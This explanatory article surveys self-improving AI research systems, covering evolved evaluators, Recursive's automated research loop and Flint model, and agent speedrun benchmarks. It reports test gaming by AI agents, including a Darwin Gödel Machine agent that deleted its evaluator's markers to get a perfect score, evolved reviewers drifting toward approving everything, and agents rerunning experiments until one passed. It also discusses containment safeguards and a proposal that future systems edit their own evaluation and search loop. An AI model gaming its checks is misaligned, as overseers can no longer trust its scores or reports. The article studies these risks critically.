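The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a different hand-written rule. Its designers observed that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, whose system builds on Huxley, describe its measure, clade metaproductivity, as the success rate pooled over an agent and all its descendants:

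CMP(a) = successes / (successes + failures).

| Agent | Its own tests | Its descendants' tests | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 20 | 20 of 60 | 30/80 = 37.5% |
| B | 8 of 20 | 40 of 60 | 48/80 = 60% |

If A and B had the same number of children, the DGM would favour A. Huxley favours B, which has a lower score but a more successful lineage. For each lineage, Huxley draws a random value from the range of success rates that are plausible given the tests so far, then extends the lineage with the highest draw. A lineage with few tests has a wide range, so it can still be chosen even when another has a higher observed success rate.

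The Huxley paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a search that knew the true value of this measure could implement the Gödel machine. A real search can only estimate that value from a limited number of tests. The measure still counts success at tasks, so it rewards good modifications only to the extent that they lead to higher task scores.

Zhang and colleagues used a related measure to pick the hyperagents for their transfer test. For each agent, they averaged its descendants' gains relative to it, multiplying each gain by 0.6 for every generation between the agent and the descendant. They therefore deliberately chose agents whose descendants improved quickly.

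The Mendel Gödel Machine's win over Huxley in a matched comparison shows that there was still room for a better search rule.

### Sharing discoveries between branches

In both the DGM and Huxley, an agent on one branch learns nothing from discoveries on another. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets agents share these discoveries. Each iteration selects two parents and pools their past edits, a failed task from each, and the logs of what went wrong. Both parents then use the whole pool to produce a child.

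The parents are the agents with the highest values of α√nov, where α is an agent's score and nov is its average distance from the four agents most similar to it. The distance between two agents ranges from 0 if they solve the same tasks to 1 if they solve none in common. Unlike the DGM's count of children, nov measures how novel an agent's behaviour is.

The system reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for a DGM that Weng and colleagues implemented themselves. The comparison is fair in some ways, since both methods produced the same number of agents and switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Sonnet 4.5 at the same point. The rise from 20.0% to 71.0% is partly due to the better model, but the switch doesn't explain the gap between the methods.

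The SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks, however. A score of 56.7% matches 34 of 60 tasks but no whole number out of 500, while 71.0% matches 355 of 500 but no whole number out of 60. Averaging over several tests could also produce these scores, so the comparison is uncertain but not necessarily unequal.

Weng and colleagues also compare their system with two human-designed agents, OpenHands, which scored 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and Aider, which scored 52.0% on Polyglot. Both used GPT-5, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the agent's design from that of the model.

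### A judge that changes between epochs

All these systems keep their evaluator fixed. That is a problem for tasks such as writing papers, which have no benchmark. Past conference decisions are public and provide a benchmark for reviewing papers, so the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves reviewers on those decisions and uses them to score the writers. Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

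Writers, reviewers and the meta agent share one editable program. The search alternates between long periods called epochs, in which the judge stays fixed, and checkpoints, at which it can change:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the task agents.
2. The search also produces rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as conference decisions or human grades.
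3. At a checkpoint, the evaluator with the best anchor score takes over. If there is a tie, the current one stays.
4. After a change, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. It rescores old agents only when the search returns to them.

Step 4 is needed because an agent that scored 80% with a lenient judge may be worse than one that scored 60% with a strict judge. The checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, which limits total rescoring to twice the search budget.

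To avoid favoring evaluators that were merely lucky, the system ranks them by the 5th percentile of the success rates that are plausible given their record. An evaluator that gets 5 out of 5 examples right scores about 0.61, so it ranks below one that gets 45 out of 50 right, which scores about 0.80. Because the anchor stays the same, evaluators that compete on it alone are also less likely to cycle than Hillis's parasites, whose scores depended only on their current opponents.

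### Results with a changing judge

The baseline in most experiments combined hyperagents with Huxley's search and a fixed evaluator, and used the same models as the Red Queen system. Iacob and colleagues compared the two at similar numbers of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, which is a better comparison than one at equal numbers of iterations. But they ran only one search per method in the main experiments on coding, papers and proofs.

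On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the Red Queen coder solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) and the baseline solved 21 (75.0%), both using GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. On Polyglot, the coder scored 71.7% and the baseline 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166, and the difference on either benchmark could easily be due to chance.

Better judging also seems unlikely to have produced the DeepSWE result. Coders there had real tests, and the evolving judge was an additional code reviewer. The search replaced this reviewer 11 times, but the winning coder appeared after the third replacement. Until the last replacement, the reviewers accepted nearly every patch (proposed code change), including most that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such a reviewer gives the search almost no signal. Working on two tasks at once may have helped in another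 way, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected both the coder and the reviewer.

The results on paper writing are stronger. Writers drafted papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, and a panel of four automated reviewers judged 100 drafts from each writer. The panel accepted 38.8% of the Red Queen drafts and 21.8% of the baseline's, with about the same token use. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search, but without it the figures are 42.0% and 25.7%. However, no human expert read the drafts, and the automated reviewers disagreed widely. Their acceptance rates for the best writer found in the whole search ranged from 5% to 86%.

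Hyperagents and the Red Queen Gödel Machine both scored 3.73 out of 7 on Olympiad proofs in an early comparison by Iacob and colleagues. The best Red Queen prover, found later, averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed pipeline. Without the grader that had evolved alongside it, the prover averaged 4.03 and the pipeline 4.08. The prover also earned full marks less often, 48.3% of the time compared with 55.0%. The test had only 20 problems, so these results don't show that the prover is better than the pipeline.

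A separate experiment, with five searches per method, kept the same evaluator but made the robot's walking task harder over time by adding obstacles. All five searches produced rewards that made the robot jump in the held-out test, compared with three of five when the task stayed the same. The average jumping score rose from 0.306 to 0.365. Iacob and colleagues say this matches Hyperagents at about a quarter of the cost, but they used a cheaper model and more tokens, so the saving comes from the model's price rather than a more efficient search.

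### Guarding against a lenient judge

A search that can replace its judge might drift towards one that approves everything. Testing each new judge on the anchor is the first safeguard, but it isn't enough. The baseline's reviewer predicted 88% of conference decisions correctly, yet it accepted machine-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Its anchor contained only papers submitted by real researchers, so the reviewer could be accurate on those and still be easy for a writing agent to satisfy.

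The second safeguard targets this weakness. When a reviewer loses its place, the system collects the machine-written papers that it had accepted and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score becomes

Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4,

where p₊ is its accuracy on papers that conferences accepted, p₋ its accuracy on papers they rejected, and r the share of the collected machine-written papers that it rejects. A reviewer that accepts everything scores 0.5, and so does one that rejects everything, so neither extreme pays.

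The reviewer that won under this rule accepted 32% of the human papers and about 30% of the machine-written ones. Its accuracy on conference decisions was 80%, lower than the lenient reviewer's 88%.

The rule assumes that the collected papers deserved rejection, which nobody checked. If some were good, the new reviewer may have learned to recognise machine-written prose instead of weak research. Equal acceptance rates may also be the wrong target, because a draft based only on another paper's abstract probably has no new research behind it and arguably should be accepted less often than a real submission.

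A test that kept the same reviewer throughout shows why Iacob and colleagues wanted one that changes. By the end of the search, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one.

### The safety argument

Hughes and colleagues' definition implies a safety problem. If an observer stops learning at some point, an open-ended system will always go on to produce something harder for that observer to predict. A safety review of existing versions is therefore a poorer guide to later ones. *Open questions in creating safe open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses this conflict between control and creativity. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues for putting safety first.

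The same definition requires learnability, so people who keep studying the system should in principle be able to keep up. The argument is therefore strongest when new versions arrive faster than anyone can study them, which Zhang and colleagues accept could happen.

An editable evaluator makes the problem worse because the first version of the system and the thousandth may not have taken the same test. A higher score may then mean a better agent or an easier test. The DGM agent that deleted its evaluator's markers got its perfect score by changing the test.

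Iacob and colleagues reply, in effect, that a fixed judge isn't safe either, because agents learn to exploit it. Their system lets the judge evolve but keeps the anchor out of the agents' reach, so a point of reference remains. This seems a good answer where the anchor resembles what the system produces, but it is weaker for machine-written papers, where the anchor failed to reveal the reviewer's leniency. Iacob and colleagues also acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that a good anchor limits them to its standards.

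Zhang and colleagues rely more on containment. Their agents ran in isolated environments with no general network access and with limits on time and computing. The agents never saw the test tasks, and the researchers published logs of every edit. They concede that hiding the test tasks doesn't stop agents from gaming the training score, and that such safeguards may become impractical as systems grow more capable. They also argue that safety shouldn't depend only on absolute guarantees or on fully understanding the system. Society will have to weigh the benefits, such as faster science, against how far it is willing to trust systems that it can't check continuously.

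One of the current safeguards in *Hyperagents* is that hyperagents can't edit the evaluator or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. But the paper also describes these limits as obstacles to further progress, and proposes that future systems gradually gain the ability to change the search loop, the evaluation, the execution environment and eventually the hardware.

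## Recursive's automated AI research system

Hyperagents and the systems before them rewrote the code around a language model but did not change the model itself. Recursive Superintelligence, a San Francisco company usually called Recursive, wants to automate all of AI research, including how models are designed and trained. It came out of stealth in May 2026 with $650 million in funding at a $4.65 billion valuation, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of its lead investors. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports the company's claim that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself "via open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation".

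Two of the founders have worked on open-endedness for years. Jeff Clune helped develop MAP-Elites, Go-Explore, POET and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Tim Rocktäschel led the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the formal definition with Hughes and others. The chief executive, Richard Socher, has a background in language processing research.

Socher uses "open-ended" more loosely than that definition allows. In an interview, *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (Brandom, 2026), he gave biological evolution and Genie 3, DeepMind's world-generating model, as examples. But Genie 3 creates whatever world a user describes, so the user supplies most of the new ideas.

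### The research loop

Recursive published its first results on 11 June. According to Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), the system works towards a given objective in five steps:

1. It proposes an idea.
2. It writes the code to try the idea.
3. It runs an experiment.
4. It checks whether any improvement is real, or comes from luck or a flaw in the test.
5. It uses what it has learned to choose the next experiment.

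The system runs many of these threads over long periods and combines promising branches. The company says it uses principles of open-ended algorithms, but in this description it doesn't specify which ones. It also doesn't say whether the system keeps weak candidates as stepping stones or rewards novelty, or how the system decides which branch to extend. In the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) notes that the founders are guarded about exactly how the company is proceeding.

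### Three records

| Benchmark | Measure | Previous best | Recursive | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Bits per byte after five minutes of training (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 | 2.8% lower |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Seconds of training to reach a fixed loss (lower is better) | 79.7 | 77.5 | 2.8% lower |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average score of 235 GPU kernels (higher is better) | 0.699 | 0.754 | 7.9% higher |

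The NanoChat task is to train a small language model as well as possible in five minutes on one GPU. The score, in bits per byte, measures how well the model predicts text it wasn't trained on, and lower is better. If the model gives the next piece of text a probability of 1/2, that piece adds 1 bit to the total, and a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits. The score is this total divided by the length of the text in bytes. Recursive's model scores 0.9109, which is 0.0263 lower than the previous best.

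The previous best came from a public project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents worked on the task together. Recursive also compared how long each solution takes to match an earlier overnight run by Andrej Karpathy, who created the benchmark. Its own solution was about 1.3 times as fast as the previous best, which means it needed about 23% less training time.

One of the biggest gains came from tables that store information about pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, so the system uses hashing to fit them into a table of manageable size. The model can then look up a common pair instead of computing its meaning each time. Adding these tables changes the model's design rather than just its settings, although it builds on existing techniques.

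Recursive also ran the system from a much more basic starting model. The score improved from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the public project's best. The company acknowledges that this doesn't prove the system rediscovered the public techniques independently, because its language models may have learned them in training. The result is 0.0235 worse than the one from the standard starting model, a difference nearly as large as the headline gain of 0.0263. Unless the second search was much shorter, the human design decisions in the standard starting model seem to have mattered a lot.

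The NanoGPT task is to train a small model on eight GPUs until its loss falls to 3.28. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 27. People had set 83 records before Recursive's attempt. The company describes its 2.2-second gain as similar to or larger than recent human contributions, which is a sensible comparison. But in Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS* (2026), Socher says the system "can outperform years of human optimization". The system took 2.8% off the training time that people had reached after those years, which is a much smaller achievement than matching all their progress.

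On SOL-ExecBench, a kernel scores 0.5 if it is as fast as well-optimised code in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and 1 if it reaches the hardware's estimated limit. The average gap to a score of 1 fell by 18%, from 0.301 to 0.246. The average score rose from 0.637 to 0.724 in one category but only from 0.746 to 0.761 in another.

### Luck, score gaming and outside checks

Recursive took some care over its comparisons. On NanoChat, it removed minor tricks that had raised the score of the public project's solution without improving the model. It also averaged the final results over ten random seeds, which makes it less likely that a solution won by luck. It released code from the runs for others to inspect.

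Outside confirmation was more limited. In his 1 July talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) said that NVIDIA had helped check the kernels for score gaming and that nearly all of them had held up. But this is Socher's account, and NVIDIA is an investor in the company. At the time of the talk, the official timing for the NanoGPT record was still pending, and the company's code repository gave 77.3 seconds instead of 77.5.

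Each of the three searches selected candidates by the same measure it reported, so none of the results is a held-out gain. A trick that helps a small model trained for five minutes may also do little for a large one trained for months. The tables of word pairs, for example, might be unnecessary in a large model, which could learn the common pairs with enough training. Adding the tables to a series of larger models would show whether they still help.

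### A model built with the system

In October 2026, Recursive released Flint, a coding model that runs on a laptop. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a small team of people and agents built it from scratch in under four months as a practical test of the research system, now called the Eureka Machine. Flint has 40 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion for each token, which makes it fast.

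Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA que habría sido construido casi* (2026) reports that the Eureka Machine started from a 35-billion-parameter design and tried different configurations before settling on one. It then compressed the output layer to 4 bits per number, which is unusual, and added a training stage in which the compressed model learned from the uncompressed one. In the company's tests, the compressed version scored only 0.7 points lower. These decisions cover much more of the work of building a model than the June benchmarks did.

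Recursive reports that Flint scores 74.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped using because of faulty tests and leaked answers. It also reports 89.7% on SWE-bench Pro v2 and 54.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on the command line. Digital Magazin's *Recursive Flint in Ollama braucht mehr als 16 GB RAM* notes that all these figures come from Recursive. Neither NVIDIA nor Ollama, which makes a program for running models locally, cites independent measurements.

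A later version, Flint 1.1, completes 93.5% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, up from 67%, according to company figures in IlSoftware.it's *Claude Code gratis e senza cloud*. The new training focused on tool commands, which fail if their format is wrong. As with the hyperagents that learned to review papers, much of this gain may therefore come from correct formatting rather than better programming.

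It is hard to judge how much of Flint is the system's own work. Socher told *Wired* that AI had made and improved almost every aspect of the process, while the company said in its announcement only that the Eureka Machine "helped develop" nearly every part. A useful control would be a team of the same size with the same computing budget and an ordinary coding agent. Flint's scores don't show whether the Eureka Machine became a better researcher by building it. Comparing the system's June and October versions with a measure like improvement@k would test that.

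### Ordinary agents on a similar task

Coding agents without any special search algorithm can also set records on this kind of benchmark. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect describes letting two standard coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, work on a related speedrun for two weeks. This version counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes mainly to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights. After about 10,000 training runs, the best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

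Prime Intellect followed this with a larger and stricter test, described in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It ran 153 attempts with 18 models, each on eight GPUs and without internet access. The agents started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, while the best human entry by then took 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model on eight fixed seeds and beat the target loss by a small margin, so that luck alone would succeed only about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect set these rules because earlier agents had repeated runs until one passed.

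The table gives the best run for five of the models.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Agent time (days) | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

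Fable led Opus by 35 steps after 24 hours, which could easily be chance, since two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps by then. Fable's large final lead came after a run three times as long. It saved 280 steps on the first day but only 284 more over the next 7.7 days, or about 37 a day.

No run produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, and their results differed because of how they tested them. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one noisy result or a bug in their own code. The strongest models kept ideas with weak results, retested them when the recipe changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Fable also tried pairs of changes that each made the model worse on their own but improved it when combined.

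These are the stepping stones that archives are supposed to preserve, but here an agent preserved them with ordinary notes. This makes it harder to say what open-ended algorithms contributed to Recursive's results. The company has compared its system with the public NanoChat project and the leading kernel entries, but those may have used different models and less computing. A proper test would give the Eureka Machine and an ordinary agent the same models and budget.

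Prime Intellect also cites a less favourable result from Intology, whose agents spent about 2.7 days on a NanoGPT benchmark and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. Results like these vary a lot with the model and the rules.

### Machine-written papers

Speedruns only test research whose results can be scored. The AI Scientist, which Clune helped design and Sakana AI released in 2024, is meant to automate whole papers. It proposes an idea, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers written by a second version to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-written but not which. One of the three scored high enough to be accepted, and Sakana AI then withdrew it as planned.

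This was a human judgement, but a lenient one. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference, and Sakana AI's staff had picked the three submissions from a larger set. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) reported that coding errors ruined 42% of the first version's experiments and that the system often mistook established ideas for new ones. Both assessments involve much older models than those in Prime Intellect's test, so coding errors are probably less common now. The ability to recognise new ideas may have improved less, since none of the 153 speedrun attempts produced a fundamentally new method.

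Sakana AI has since set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, as Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* announces.

### How much faster does research get?

The largest AI companies are automating their research with general-purpose agents. Anthropic says that its model Claude now leads 26% of the company's model research and development, up from less than 1% in February, although the company used its own models to make the ratings. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) explains that "leading" a task means completing most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision.

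A share of 26% doesn't imply a dramatic acceleration. If the tasks that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35. The effect could be smaller, because people still supervise those tasks. It could also be larger if Claude speeds up other tasks too, or runs experiments that nobody would have had time for. In the same month, Anthropic reported that it found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI, which fits this rough calculation.

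Other measures are harder to interpret. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 460* an eightfold increase in lines of code at Anthropic, and describes the company's data as a preliminary sign of recursive self-improvement. But AI can write code that is longer than necessary, and more code may not lead to more discoveries.

Whether research keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose a system becomes 10 points better at research, and this leads to a further gain of r × 10 points in the next round, r² × 10 in the one after, and so on. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20 points. If r is 1, every round adds another 10 points, and if r is above 1, the gains keep growing. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time was a feedback loop with a very small r.

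Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet self-sustaining, which in this simple model means that r is below 1. However, r may rise as models take over more of the work, or fall as the easy improvements run out. None of the laboratories' headline figures measures r directly. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen (2026) finds that reliable measurement of self-improvement is the field's most neglected area.

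### Who sets the goal and checks the result

Socher agrees that the June results were not recursive self-improvement (RSI). In his talk, he reserved that term for a system that recognises its own shortcomings and can change everything about itself, including its training, in the next version. He called a system that improves a small separate model an important milestone, but said "it's not actual RSI". He expects RSI to follow because AI "is code and AI can code now", and because learned methods have repeatedly replaced manual ones, as Clune argued in 2019.

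Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, is more doubtful. He told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI isn't yet good enough at judging its own results. A system that can't judge its results may stop improving itself after the first round.

Recursive's June benchmarks avoided both problems because the company chose ones with clear measures, little noise and tests it could protect against gaming. People had therefore already set the goal and worked out most of how to check the results. Flint is a harder case because a coding model has to be useful for many tasks, and no single score measures that.

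Rocktäschel's argument for automation draws on the writer Stanisław Lem, who predicted that knowledge would eventually grow faster than people could absorb it. That is a good reason to want automated research, but it doesn't make research easier to automate. It also makes Yang's second objection more serious, because people who can't keep up with the results can't check them.

Clune puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. As a founder he has a stake in the forecast, though it is more cautious than his company's slogan. He compares the field to image generation a decade ago, which produced poor pictures then but realistic ones soon after, and says that solutions to all the remaining obstacles exist and only need refining. The comparison leaves out Yang's main concern. Anyone can see at a glance whether a picture of a face looks right, but testing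 whether a research idea works at full scale can take months of computing.
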